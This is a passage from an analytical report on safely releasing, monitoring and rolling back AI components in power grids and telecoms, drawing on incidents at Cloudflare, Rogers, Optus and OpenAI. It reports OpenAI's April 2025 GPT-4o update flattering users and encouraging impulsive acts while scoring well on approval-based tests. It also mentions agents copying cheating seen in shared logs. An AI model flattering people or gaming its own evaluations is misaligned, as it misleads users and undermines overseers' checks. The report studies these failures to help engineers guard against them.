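One of the reforms caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automatic task meant to replace the risky manual removal of addresses awaiting deletion. Because of a bug in how the task requested the list of those addresses, the server treated the request as one for all customer-supplied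 addresses, and the task began deleting them.

The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks of addresses in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Tuber and Trumic say the other 75% were spared because the change took effect step by step. But the task had no health check between steps, so it was hardly a staged release, and at the same pace it would have finished in a little over three hours. Cloudflare had a staging environment with data close to the live data and had tested the steps a customer would take, but not the task running by itself. It planned to add a check that halts any unusually fast or broad withdrawal. Full recovery took about five hours because some customers had lost other settings along with their addresses.

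### Rogers and the misuse of earlier success

On 8 July 2022, an upgrade at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, cut off more than 12 million customers. Mobile service, home internet and many emergency calls failed across the country. The upgrade had seven phases. The first five had gone well, and the sixth caused the outage. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the telecoms regulator, found that the earlier successes had lowered the sixth phase's risk rating.

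Rogers had first rated the process as high risk. Its algorithm counted earlier successes, so the rating dropped to medium for later phases and to low for the sixth. A low rating meant staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory, seek approval from senior managers or give it extra scrutiny. The change deleted a filter that limited how much routing information certain routers passed on to the core of the network. Xona Partners say that, under industry practice, such a change would be rated high risk and require a laboratory test.

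The phases were different changes, but the algorithm treated them as repeated trials of one change. If a utility has installed a model successfully at five substations, those results are relevant evidence for installing the same model at a sixth, but they provide almost no evidence about whether removing a safety limit there is safe. Even for identical changes, five successes are weak evidence, because the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is still 45%.

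Rogers also had little chance to stop after a small first step. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted the filter on the first of the affected routers, and within two minutes the network core began to fail. A canary offers little protection when its effects can spread this fast. Limits on how much routing information each core router would accept could have contained the damage, but Rogers had not set any.

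Engineers then needed about 14 hours to find the cause. They had made several changes in the same maintenance window and at first focused on the wrong equipment. They had also lost remote access to the routers, because the network they used for repairs depended on the one that had failed. Rogers has since adopted a new rating method that would have classed the change as high risk, though Xona Partners caution that the method is complex and only use will show how well it works. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) notes that Rogers confirmed it had carried out all the recommended measures.

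A failure at the Australian company Optus in September 2025 followed a similar pattern. The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that a firewall upgrade blocked about 600 emergency calls over 14 hours, after 15 similar upgrades had succeeded. This upgrade had also been rated low-risk, according to TelSoc's *News and Events*. Critical Comms' *Optus updates* explains that staff had first diverted calls to another part of the network in the earlier upgrades, but apparently skipped that step this time. Checks afterwards looked normal because ordinary calls still worked and Optus did not specifically monitor emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*.

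### Urgent security updates

Releasing an update slowly is risky when attackers already know about a weakness, because every site waiting for the update remains exposed. Suppose a company has 1,000 sites and an update has a 1% chance of disabling every site it reaches. Releasing it everywhere at once disables 10 sites on average. If attackers have a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of breaking into each unprotected site, a four-hour staged release that leaves half the sites unprotected on average leads to an expected 0.2 break-ins. Staging is better unless a break-in is more than about 50 times as harmful as a disabled site.

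If attackers are a hundred times as active, the same four hours lead to 20 break-ins, and releasing everywhere at once may be the better choice. But shortening the staged release to half an hour would reduce the break-ins to 2.5 and still catch a fault that disables sites immediately. When a change is urgent, it is usually better to shorten the stages than to skip them.

Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began while its engineers were protecting customers from a serious weakness in React, a widely used tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). They gradually released a change that let the firewall examine larger requests. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off with a second change, which went to the whole network within seconds. The second change triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare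 handled failed. Service returned after 25 minutes, when engineers had reversed the second change.

The update that protected customers went out slowly, while the instant change only switched off a tool that engineers did not need at the time. They used the fast route because it was standard for such switches. They had used it safely many times, but never on this type of rule. The reforms Cloudflare announced after the November outage would probably have limited the damage, but it had not finished them.

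Manual overrides create a similar risk. In an incident before the October outage, Microsoft's protection system blocked a faulty configuration for Azure Front Door, but a manual override let it through, disrupting service mainly in Europe and Africa. Operators need a way to bypass the normal procedure in an emergency, but the bypass can still include a second person's approval, one canary site and a few minutes' wait. A plant operator may also be able to disconnect a vulnerable controller from outside networks while engineers test the update, which gives them time that a web company does not have.

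A file that is replaced every few minutes can't go through a twelve-day canary. Each new file can still go to a few machines for a minute before the rest, and software can check its size, its format and how far it differs from the last one. Engineers can use the long canary only for changes to whatever produces the files, including the database behind it. For the load-shedding model, routine forecasts would go out after a quick check, while any change to the forecasting program would go through every stage.

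## When does monitoring trigger a rollback, and what can rollback not undo?

A rollback limits the harm from a bad change only if engineers notice the fault in time and the older version still works in the conditions at the time of the rollback. Engineers therefore start monitoring before the release to learn what readings are normal. They continue after the change has reached every site, because some faults appear only then.

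### What to watch

A fault may first show up in the AI component's inputs, its outputs, the physical process or the service that people receive. The load-shedding model's inputs are frequency readings, which engineers can check for gaps, frozen values and patterns unlike any in the training data. Its outputs are the amounts of load that each stage would disconnect. A sudden jump in these amounts, or a wide gap between them and the conventional settings, can reveal a fault even when the grid is running normally.

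Engineers monitor the physical process by tracking frequency, voltage and breaker positions. The alarm should use different instruments from the model, because one faulty sensor could otherwise affect both. Service to customers matters most, but the harm has already begun by the time they lose power. Unusual inputs give earlier warning but more false alarms, so an engineer might pause a release because of an unusual input and roll it back because of an unusual output.

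When a component acts only in emergencies, engineers have little to observe the rest of the time, so they can test it with simulated emergencies. Once an hour, a program could feed a simulated generator failure to a copy of the live model that has the same settings but no connection to the relays, and check the copy's output. This would expose the 0.25 Hz cut-off within an hour of its release, while the utility might wait months for a real failure.

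### How to set an alarm

The simplest alarm goes off when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, such as when frequency drops below 59.5 Hz. This works well when the danger point is known. It works less well when normal values vary, because a limit wide enough for a hot afternoon may miss a fault on a mild night.

Comparing the changed sites with an unchanged group removes much of this variation. Suppose the weather adds the same error, with a standard deviation of 3 MW, to the demand forecast for every feeder, and each feeder also has a separate error of 1 MW. The total error for one feeder then has a standard deviation of about 3.2 MW. The weather error cancels when engineers subtract one feeder's error from another's, and the difference has a standard deviation of only 1.4 MW, so a fault of a few megawatts is much easier to see. The comparison fails if the fault spreads to the unchanged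 group, as it would through a shared grid frequency. It also ends when every site has the new version, unless engineers leave a few sites on the old one.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up deviations that are too small to cross a fixed limit. Engineers express each reading as x, its distance above normal in standard deviations, and update a running total S:

new S = max(0, old S + x − k)

Subtracting the allowance k from each reading stops ordinary noise from building up in the running total S, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5, readings of 1.2, 0.9, 1.4 and 0.8 raise S to 0.7, 1.1, 2.0 and 2.3, although no single reading would cross a fixed limit of 3.

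The table shows the average number of readings before an alarm under three rules, assuming independent readings with normally distributed noise. The small fault shifts every reading by 1 standard deviation and the large one by 4.

| Alarm rule | Until a false alarm | To detect a small fault | To detect a large fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 2 | 44 | 6 | 1 |
| Fixed limit of 3 | 741 | 44 | 1.2 |
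| CUSUM with k = 0.5, h = 5 | 930 | 10 | 2 |

If a reading arrives every five minutes, the limit of 2 gives a false alarm about every 3.7 hours, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Raising the limit to 3 reduces false alarms to one every 2.6 days, but a small fault then takes 3.7 hours to detect. The CUSUM gives even fewer false alarms and detects the small fault in about 52 minutes. It detects a large fault more slowly than a fixed limit does, so engineers often use both.

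Engineers who watch 100 independent signals with a limit of 3 would still get a false alarm about every 37 minutes. Successive readings from a real grid also tend to share errors, which makes the figures in the table unreliable. A utility can find its own false-alarm rate by running the alarm on several months of records from normal service.

The right threshold for rollback depends on how harmful a missed fault would be compared with an unnecessary rollback. If a missed fault would be 100 times as harmful, engineers should roll back once the probability of a fault exceeds about 1%. The threshold should be higher if the rollback itself could interrupt service.

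### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a well-designed alarm won't catch a faulty version that scores well on everything the alarm measures. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, which meant it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

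The model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called that decision wrong.

The A/B test was a kind of canary, but it was seriously weakened because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the training signals. A model trained on approval would naturally do well in such a test. The same could happen to a utility that trained its load-shedding model to reduce complaints and then monitored complaints. The model could score very well by disconnecting too few customers, until a power station failed. Engineers should keep at least one important measure out of training and use it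 only for monitoring.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the changes' effects.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. To reduce the harm quickly, late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users later. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days.

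OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. This gives the expert testers' doubts more weight, but someone still has to decide how much doubt should stop a release.

### The time condition

Rollback can prevent a harm only if

detection time + decision time + restoration time < time to harm.

Restoration includes the time the physical process takes to respond after the old version is running again. Engineers should use pessimistic values for all four times, because a rollback that is fast enough on average may still be too slow in a particular incident.

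In the earlier grid example, the loss of a 1,000 MW power station lowers the frequency by 0.5 Hz in 3.3 seconds. We assume that further generators start to disconnect at that point. In a second example, for comparison, a bad update has left a reservoir's gates too far closed. The water is 1 metre below the top of the dam and rising by 10 cm an hour. The other times in the table are assumptions.

| | Grid frequency | Reservoir |
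|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 seconds | 45 minutes |
| Decision | Immediate, by software | 1 hour |
| Restoration | 30 seconds | 45 minutes |
| Total | 30.5 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| Time to harm | 3.3 seconds | 10 hours |

The reservoir's operator has plenty of time if someone is on duty. If the alarm sounds at night and goes unchecked for nine hours, the total delay rises to 11.5 hours and water goes over the dam. For the grid, even an automatic rollback takes about nine times too long.

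However, the load-shedding model may have had its faulty cut-off for months before the generator failed. Engineers could have rolled it back during that time without rushing, if they had been checking its outputs or planting tests. Rollback suits faults that engineers can find before an emergency, and services that can tolerate a short decline. For example, Belter and Głąbowski report that in O-RAN mobile networks, existing methods for resolving conflicts between programs may roll back a configuration after performance has dropped.

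Faster restoration makes little difference when detection or diagnosis takes most of the time. Cloudflare's engineers needed about two hours to identify the bad file in November 2025 and less than one to replace it. Detection and diagnosis took up a far larger share of the Optus failure two months earlier.

### What Optus's monitoring did not show

A firewall upgrade that began at midnight on 18 September 2025 blocked calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. Technicians at Nokia, an Optus contractor, locked a gateway without first diverting its traffic. According to a trade-press account of Kerry Schott's independent review, reproduced by TelSoc, ordinary calls failed briefly and then connected through other gateways, but most emergency calls did not.

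EFTM's *Optus grilled by Senators over Triple-Zero outage* (2025) gives the timeline that Optus presented to the Senate. The first emergency call failed at 12:18 a.m. Optus declared a major incident at 1:51 p.m., asked for a rollback at 2:20 and restored service at 2:34. The outage lasted 14 hours and 16 minutes. About 95% of that time passed before Optus declared a major incident, and the rollback took 14 minutes.

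Two days later, chief executive Stephen Rue said that no alarms had warned the company about failed emergency calls and that national call volumes had looked normal, iTnews reported. According to Schott's review, Nokia received an alert within minutes of starting work but dismissed it as a result of the planned change. After a second alert, Optus asked whether the firewall work was responsible, but nobody investigated. Checks after the work showed call failures rising, and staff missed that too. Rue was right that Optus had no alarm specifically for emergency calls, but its general monitoring had detected a problem.

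It is easy to see why technicians dismiss alerts during planned work. Suppose that 1 in 50 upgrades causes real harm, and that an alert appears in 90% of harmful upgrades and 20% of harmless ones. When an alert appears, the probability of harm is only

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 8%.

A one-minute test call is worth making after every such alert, even though more than nine in ten are false alarms, because there is an 8% chance that an emergency service is blocked.

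The failure did not stand out in the national figures because they included too many unaffected calls. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra, which answers emergency calls from all networks, receives about 32,000 a day, or nearly 19,000 in 14 hours at an even rate. During the outage, 605 callers tried to reach Triple Zero through Optus's affected network, and 455 never got through. Those 455 were 75% of the callers affected by the fault, but their missing calls were only about 2.4% of the national total, a drop Telstra could not distinguish from ordinary variation.

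An alarm on that second figure would have been hard to miss, but Optus could not easily calculate the figure. The failed calls never reached its core emergency systems, and staff needed about 12 hours to extract the records. According to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026), Optus has cut that time to about 90 minutes and now makes some 2,000 test calls a day, or one every 43 seconds, spread across small regions. If a fifth of them were in the affected states and three quarters of those failed, the first failure would appear after about five minutes on average. According to *Optus update* (Davis, 2025), Optus also now confirms that emergency calls work before and after each network change.

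### Fallback control and the Simplex design

When a rollback would take too long, a fallback controller has to act first. The Simplex architecture, a design for safety-critical systems, pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that engineers understand well enough to trust. A monitor checks the state of the process at short intervals and switches from the advanced controller to the simpler one if the state reaches a safety boundary. Engineers can then investigate and roll back the advanced controller without hurrying.

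Simplex is attractive for neural networks because the monitor works without any information about the AI component's reasoning. But engineers have to place the boundary where the simple controller can still recover, even if the AI component takes the worst possible actions until the next check. Suppose the reservoir's monitor checks the level every 15 minutes and the gates take 30 minutes to open. If the level can rise by at most 10 cm an hour, it could rise by 7.5 cm before the gates are fully open, so the boundary must be at least that far below the top of the dam.

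The calculation can be wrong if the model behind it is wrong. In a storm that raises the level by 40 cm an hour, the water could rise 30 cm in the same 45 minutes and go over the dam before the gates were open. If water flowed in faster than the open gates could release it, no boundary would be low enough. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but a wide margin makes the monitor take control away from the AI component on many ordinary days, so the operator loses much of the component's benefit.

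The utility's fallback would be the conventional load-shedding scheme. Its relays act within a fraction of a second, fast enough for the 3.3 seconds available. But the scheme was designed for falling frequency, and in the Iberian blackout disconnecting customers also tended to raise a voltage that was already too high. A fallback proven in some conditions may fail in others, including the unusual conditions that cause an AI component to fail.

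The switch can also cause trouble. If the monitor returns control to the AI component as soon as the process is back inside the boundary, the same fault may push it out again, and control will pass back and forth. Engineers usually prevent this by requiring a wider margin, a waiting period or a person's approval before the AI component regains control. When many sites share a fault, their monitors may all switch at once, which could disturb the grid as much as the 200 synchronised batteries in the earlier example.

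A fallback may also fail to start when the main system is only partly broken. A mobile phone that loses its own network is supposed to make emergency calls through another company's network. During the Optus outage, only 66 of the 605 callers got through this way. Optus's network was still working for ordinary calls, so some phones kept trying it instead of searching for another.

An earlier configuration change seems to have made this worse. A timer determined how long a phone would keep attempting an emergency call before trying an alternative. Optus had shortened it to 10 seconds, compared with 150 to 600 seconds on other networks, because some Google Pixel phones could not reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call. According to the account of Schott's review, the shorter setting was meant to allow faster retries but appears to have reduced the chance of camping on. Testing the fallback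 only with the whole network switched off would not have revealed this.

### Human override

An operator also needs a way to take control, such as Gartner's "kill-switch", when something looks wrong but no alarm has gone off. Switching off the load-shedding model alone could leave the grid without protection, so the switch should also start the conventional scheme. It should work even when the main network is down, unlike the remote access that Rogers' engineers relied on in 2022.

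No person can intervene within 3.3 seconds, so an override is useful mainly for slower processes and for faults that someone notices before an emergency. Official guidance therefore advises operators to set fallback thresholds in advance.

The people who notice a problem often have no authority to act on it. Between 10:13 a.m. and 2:11 p.m., five customers accurately reported to Optus's call centre that they could not reach Triple Zero. The operators followed a script about immediate danger and did not pass on the reports. Optus now requires staff to escalate any such report.

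A utility could avoid a long wait for permission by letting any control engineer on duty order a rollback without a manager's approval. A tired or mistaken engineer could cause an outage, but limiting this authority to one rehearsed action, a return to the last known good configuration, reduces that risk. Engineers should need more approval to release the change again than to withdraw it.

### What a rollback must restore

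An AI component's behaviour depends on more than its weights, so engineers have to restore everything that changed with them. Suppose the new load-shedding model takes frequency deviations in millihertz and the old one takes them in hertz. If engineers restore the old model but not the old data feed, the model will treat a fall of 0.2 Hz as one of 200 Hz. They also have to restore the old thresholds, since a score of 0.8 may mean different things in different versions.

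Stored data can make a rollback impossible. If the new version has saved records in a format the old one can't read, the old one may crash on startup. Engineers can avoid this by using a format both versions can read until they are confident they won't need to roll back. That period should be longer than the slowest fault they expect would take to appear. In the Azure outage of October 2025, a release overwrote the last known good configuration, so engineers should also keep that configuration where a release can't overwrite it.

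A language-model agent may also have a memory, such as notes it reads before each task. If a faulty version of a maintenance agent wrote that alarms from a certain pump are always false, the restored version could read the note and ignore those alarms too. Deleting the whole memory would remove the error but also any record of repairs under way. Storing the date and model version with every note is better, because engineers can then remove only the suspect ones. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheating they saw in a shared record, so engineers should check shared logs as well as the agent's own memory.

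Engineers should withdraw any extra permissions given to the new version before they restore the old one. For example, if the new version could open breakers and the old one could only give advice, a rollback that leaves the new permissions in place lets the old version open breakers, which it was never tested to do.

It is safest to give the model, settings, data format, memory and permissions a single version number and restore them together. Even then, a rollback removes whatever the new version had improved. For example, Optus has returned its timer to 600 seconds, so it needs to make sure the Pixel phones can still reconnect.

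### What a rollback cannot undo

Undoing an action in a simulation is easy, and Zhang and colleagues built Grid-Agent to do so whenever a plan fails. Operators can't undo actions on a live grid this way. If a bad setting has tripped generators, they have to restart the generators and reconnect them in step with the rest of the grid. The Texas solar farms recovered in about eight minutes, but a large thermal power station can take many hours, and a damaged transformer may take months to replace.

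The old version may also return to a system it was never tested on. Suppose a faulty release has tripped 10,000 MW of the earlier grid's 50,000 MW of spinning generators, and operators have disconnected enough customers to steady the frequency. With less inertia, the loss of another 1,000 MW would make the frequency fall at 0.19 Hz per second instead of 0.15. The last known good configuration was known to work on the grid as it was before the failure, so engineers should check it in the twin against the grid's present state or, if there is no time, rely on the fallback.

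Restoring Optus's gateway could not connect the calls that had already failed. Optus said in an early statement that four people had died after being unable to reach help. Chisholm, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, linked the failure to three deaths. It is unclear how many would have survived if their calls had connected.

The rollback also did not show Optus how much harm the outage had done. Optus told government officials within 20 minutes of restoring service that up to 10 calls had been affected. Staff got the first list of people to check on only after 8 p.m., and a much longer one the next morning. Some callers may still have needed help during those hours. Monitoring should therefore record who was affected, so that staff can contact them as soon as service returns. In July 2026 the regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus Mobile to court, alleging that it had breached two legal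 obligations on 1,005 occasions.

People and other systems may also have adapted to the faulty version. A ChatGPT user who acted on impulse because the faulty model encouraged it could not undo the action when the old model returned. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many people did this. In a power market, battery owners who had adjusted their charging to a new forecasting model would at first behave in ways the old model did not predict. Another AI component may also have been trained on data from the faulty period. Engineers should mark those data and check any model trained on them, because part of the fault could otherwise survive the rollback.

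### Rehearsing a rollback

A rollback changes a live system, often while that system is already in trouble, so it can itself cause an outage. OpenAI spread its withdrawal over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. This was reasonable for a chatbot once the quicker change to its instructions had reduced the harm. An operator whose equipment is approaching a dangerous limit may have to accept more risk and restore the old version everywhere at once.

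Engineers can learn which approach is safe by rehearsing both in a twin, starting from a faulty state as well as a normal one. They should include a release that has reached only half the sites, because the rollback will then have to work across a mixture of versions. A twin that omits slow file transfers or server restarts will make the rollback look faster than it is, so engineers also need to time it on live equipment. They can conveniently do this on the canary before each wider release by installing the new version, returning to the old one and confirming that everything still works.

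These rehearsals should use the written procedure that staff would follow at night. In the Optus upgrade, Nokia's staff chose a procedure from 2022 that did not automatically divert traffic before locking the gateway, although a newer one was available. Three peer reviews missed the mistake. Staff could pick an outdated rollback procedure just as easily, and a rehearsal by the engineers who wrote the current one would not reveal that risk.

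A few successful rehearsals are only modest evidence that a rollback will work. By the formula for clean test runs, ten successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. A utility that rehearses at every release will gather evidence much faster than one that rehearses once a year.

Larger exercises can test communication between organisations, which a company cannot rehearse alone. A month after the Optus outage, Australian officials ran a simulated emergency with 130 participants from across the emergency-call system. The Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero service outage* (2025) lists further exercises and a real-time platform for network data among the follow-up work. Such a platform could have helped on the day of the outage, when the actual number of failed calls was more than 40 times the first official estimate.

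## What do laws, standards and official guidance require?

The main rules on power grids, AI and automated trading don't require operators to build a digital twin, so Gartner's call for a full-scale one goes beyond them. Some rules require a test environment and most require monitoring, but often to guard against other dangers, such as hackers or market disorder.

The most relevant advice comes from CISA and its partner agencies, whose December 2025 principles are voluntary. Among binding rules, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, the next version of a North American grid standard on configuration changes, becomes mandatory in 2028. The main requirements of the EU's AI Act will apply to critical infrastructure from December 2027. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* already governs trading firms whose software sends orders to financial markets.

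| | Digital twin | Test environment | Staged release | Monitoring | Rollback or fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA principles (advice) | Recommends simulation | Recommended | Tests outside production first | Recommended | Recommends backups and a return to non-AI systems |
| CIP-010-5 (binding from 2028) | No | High-impact systems only, with an alternative | No | Every 35 days on high-impact systems, for unauthorised changes | Reversal is one accepted response to a failed check |
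| EU AI Act (binding from December 2027) | No | Requires tests but does not say where | No | Yes | Requires a safe way to stop |
| EU trading rules (binding) | No | Yes | Limits set in advance | Yes, in real time | Requires a way to cancel open orders |

### The December 2025 principles

CISA advises operators to test in stages, from simple set-ups to hardware in the loop. For systems already released, it says operators should define a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff can tell when to restore from a backup. They should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI component's outputs no longer meet performance or safety limits. The load-shedding utility could apply this advice by returning to its conventional scheme whenever the model's settings differed from the conventional ones by more than a fixed amount.

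The agencies let the operator choose that amount. They also give no minimum number of test scenarios, no length for a trial in production and no measure of how realistic a simulation should be. An operator could therefore follow the principles with either a weak test or a strong one. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in advice that covers dams, factories and power grids, but it means that outsiders can learn little about how well a particular change was tested from an operator's claim to have followed the principles.

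The advice on language models is much firmer. CISA says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. This would rule out a language model that decides when to disconnect customers, but not one that summarises maintenance records. A model that proposes a plan for staff to approve is a less clear case, because staff may not have time to check the plan in an emergency. Language models have improved greatly since the agencies wrote this, but an operator would still need thousands of realistic trials to show that dangerous mistakes are rare enough.

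The agencies also recommend, less prominently, that logs identify the AI component separately from other machines and users. This would help with rollback, because an engineer investigating a series of unexpected breaker operations might otherwise not know whether the AI component, an ordinary controller or a colleague had sent the commands.

The agencies also advise operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. The NSA (2025), the US intelligence agency that co-wrote the principles, goes further in its summary of them and says to integrate AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. A utility whose conventional load-shedding scheme works well might therefore decide that it doesn't need the model.

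### The North American grid standard

CIP-010 is one of the cybersecurity standards that utilities in the United States and much of Canada must follow. The version now in force, CIP-010-4, requires utilities to keep a baseline for each important computer system, listing its software, open network ports and security patches, and to authorise any change that departs from it. Baselines are awkward for virtual machines, which are software copies of computers that can move between physical servers. In CIP-010-5, NERC has therefore replaced them with a requirement to authorise any change that alters the behaviour of a security control, such as a firewall, a password system or protection against malicious software.

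For systems whose failure would have a high impact on the grid, the utility must also test the change before deploying it. It can use a test environment that "minimizes differences with the production environment", or test on the live system in a way that minimises harm. If it uses a test environment, it must record how that environment differs from the live one and how it accounted for the differences. A similar record would be useful for digital twins. An engineer who had to write down "the twin updates the two voltage controllers in turn, but on the grid they act together" would have a good chance of noticing the oscillation that such a twin does not reproduce.

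However, the test is meant to check that the change has not weakened the security controls, and it does not have to show how the grid would respond. In the load-shedding example, CIP-010-5 could well apply to the utility, because it covers distribution companies' automatic schemes that can disconnect 300 MW or more under a common control system. But raising the model's cut-off from 0.05 to 0.25 Hz affects no firewall, password or log, so the utility would not have to authorise or test the change under the standard. It would still have to authorise a security patch, even if the patch left the model's behaviour unchanged.

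Even the patch might not need testing beforehand. A companion standard normally classes a load-shedding scheme of this size as medium impact, while most high-impact systems are in large control centres. For a medium-impact system, the utility only has to verify that the altered security controls still work.

CIP-010 is a cybersecurity standard, so compliance with it is not evidence that an AI change is safe for the grid. Another North American standard, PRC-006, does require regional planners to simulate whether load-shedding programmes would stop a fall in frequency, but only once every five years. That interval suits relays with fixed settings. A model that recalculates its settings every five minutes would do so more than 500,000 times between studies.

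FERC, the US energy regulator, approved the new version in March 2026 in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). Utilities may adopt it early on one of three dates, the first of which is six months after the order took effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the effective date as 26 May, so the first early adoption date is in late November 2026.

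FERC's one serious concern was that several of the new requirements apply only "per system capability", so a utility can skip a required action if it can demonstrate that its equipment cannot perform it. The utility then chooses its own alternative, which is supposed to be equally effective. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings, which would also describe an AI product sealed by its vendor. In CIP-010-5, the exception covers the 35-day check for unauthorised changes. FERC ordered NERC to write criteria for using the exception, make utilities report each use, and report anonymised totals to the regulator every year. It did not require advance approval, so a regulator may learn only afterwards that a utility has decided to leave a device unmonitored.

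### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers ("providers" in the Act) must test these systems before sale against measures and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. They must also keep logs, monitor the system in service and give the people overseeing it a way to stop it safely. These requirements do not mention digital twins or canary releases, but a supplier could use both to meet them.

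These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include critical infrastructure according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products with their own EU safety laws, such as lifts. For machinery and aircraft, lawmakers instead write similar requirements into the laws for those sectors.

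The same regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component to one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. A system used only for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimising performance or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The load-shedding model would almost certainly qualify because its purpose is to prevent a blackout.

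A battery controller is harder to classify. Its owner may use it only to trade electricity for profit, and the failure of one 5 MW battery would endanger nobody, but 200 of them responding at once could disturb the whole grid. Because the definition concerns the failure of a system, each owner could reasonably conclude that theirs is harmless. The Act is therefore poorly suited to emergent behaviour, which can arise even when every system works as its supplier intended.

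#### When a change needs a new assessment

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For critical infrastructure, the supplier does this check itself. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change not planned for in the original assessment that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

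Raising the cut-off to 0.25 Hz ought to count as a substantial change, because it makes the model much less accurate in an emergency. But the engineer who made the change saw no effect on an ordinary day and might have called it minor. Somebody may have to run the tests required for a substantial change just to find out whether a change is substantial. A sensible operator would therefore run a short set of emergency scenarios after every change and use the results to decide how much further assessment the change needs.

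Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn in service are not substantial modifications if the supplier described them in advance and included them in the original assessment. This is useful for a model that retrains itself every week, because a full assessment each time would be impractical.

Older systems get a more generous exemption. A supplier that lawfully puts at least one unit of a system on the market before the new duties apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays unchanged. The European Union says any significant change to the design ends this exemption. That gives suppliers a reason to sell a first unit before December 2027, and later to avoid improvements or describe them as insignificant. The regulation does not specify whether new weights in an otherwise unchanged program are a significant change to its design.

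### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

The United States has developed the idea of changes fixed in advance much further for medical devices. A law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without asking the FDA again if it follows the plan. Any other significant change needs a new application.

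A plan for the load-shedding model might let the utility move the cut-off between 0.03 and 0.08 Hz. A change outside that range, such as to 0.25 Hz, would need a full review. Each new value within the range would first have to pass tests on 3,000 fresh scenarios in the twin, all the recorded disturbances and the actual relay. The plan would also name the stages of release and the readings that trigger a rollback. This kind of plan is the most promising existing approach to regulating AI that changes often, because a regulator examines the testing method once, before any change is urgent.

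A plan for a grid would need smaller first steps than one for a medical scanner. A faulty scanner update harms patients one at a time, and a hospital can compare its results with those of other hospitals, whereas every customer on a grid shares the same frequency. The grid plan would also need an expiry date, because a range that was safe when the regulator approved it may become unsafe after several power stations close.

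### The rules for algorithmic trading

Trading firms have the most complete set of binding rules on such changes. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it must test that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, contribute to disorderly trading or fail in a stressed market. It must run these tests in an environment separate from the live one. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release, and the firm must record what changed, when, who changed it and who approved it. An engineer facing a sudden fault could use this record to list the latest changes within minutes.

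The firm must then set limits in advance on the price, value and number of orders, the number of markets and the size of its positions. The European Commission explains that these limits should be cautious and the monitoring closer than usual, even if the algorithm has already worked well in another market. In 2022, by contrast, Rogers let earlier successes lower the risk rating of a different change.

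Once a year, firms also have to test their systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Testing beyond recent experience would suit a power grid too, but six months would be too short a period. On a grid that averages four major disturbances a year, about 14% of six-month periods would contain no major disturbance on which to base the test.

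Trading firms must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, though it can't reverse completed trades. Cancelling orders is usually safe for the market, but a grid operator that copied this rule would also need a fallback control.

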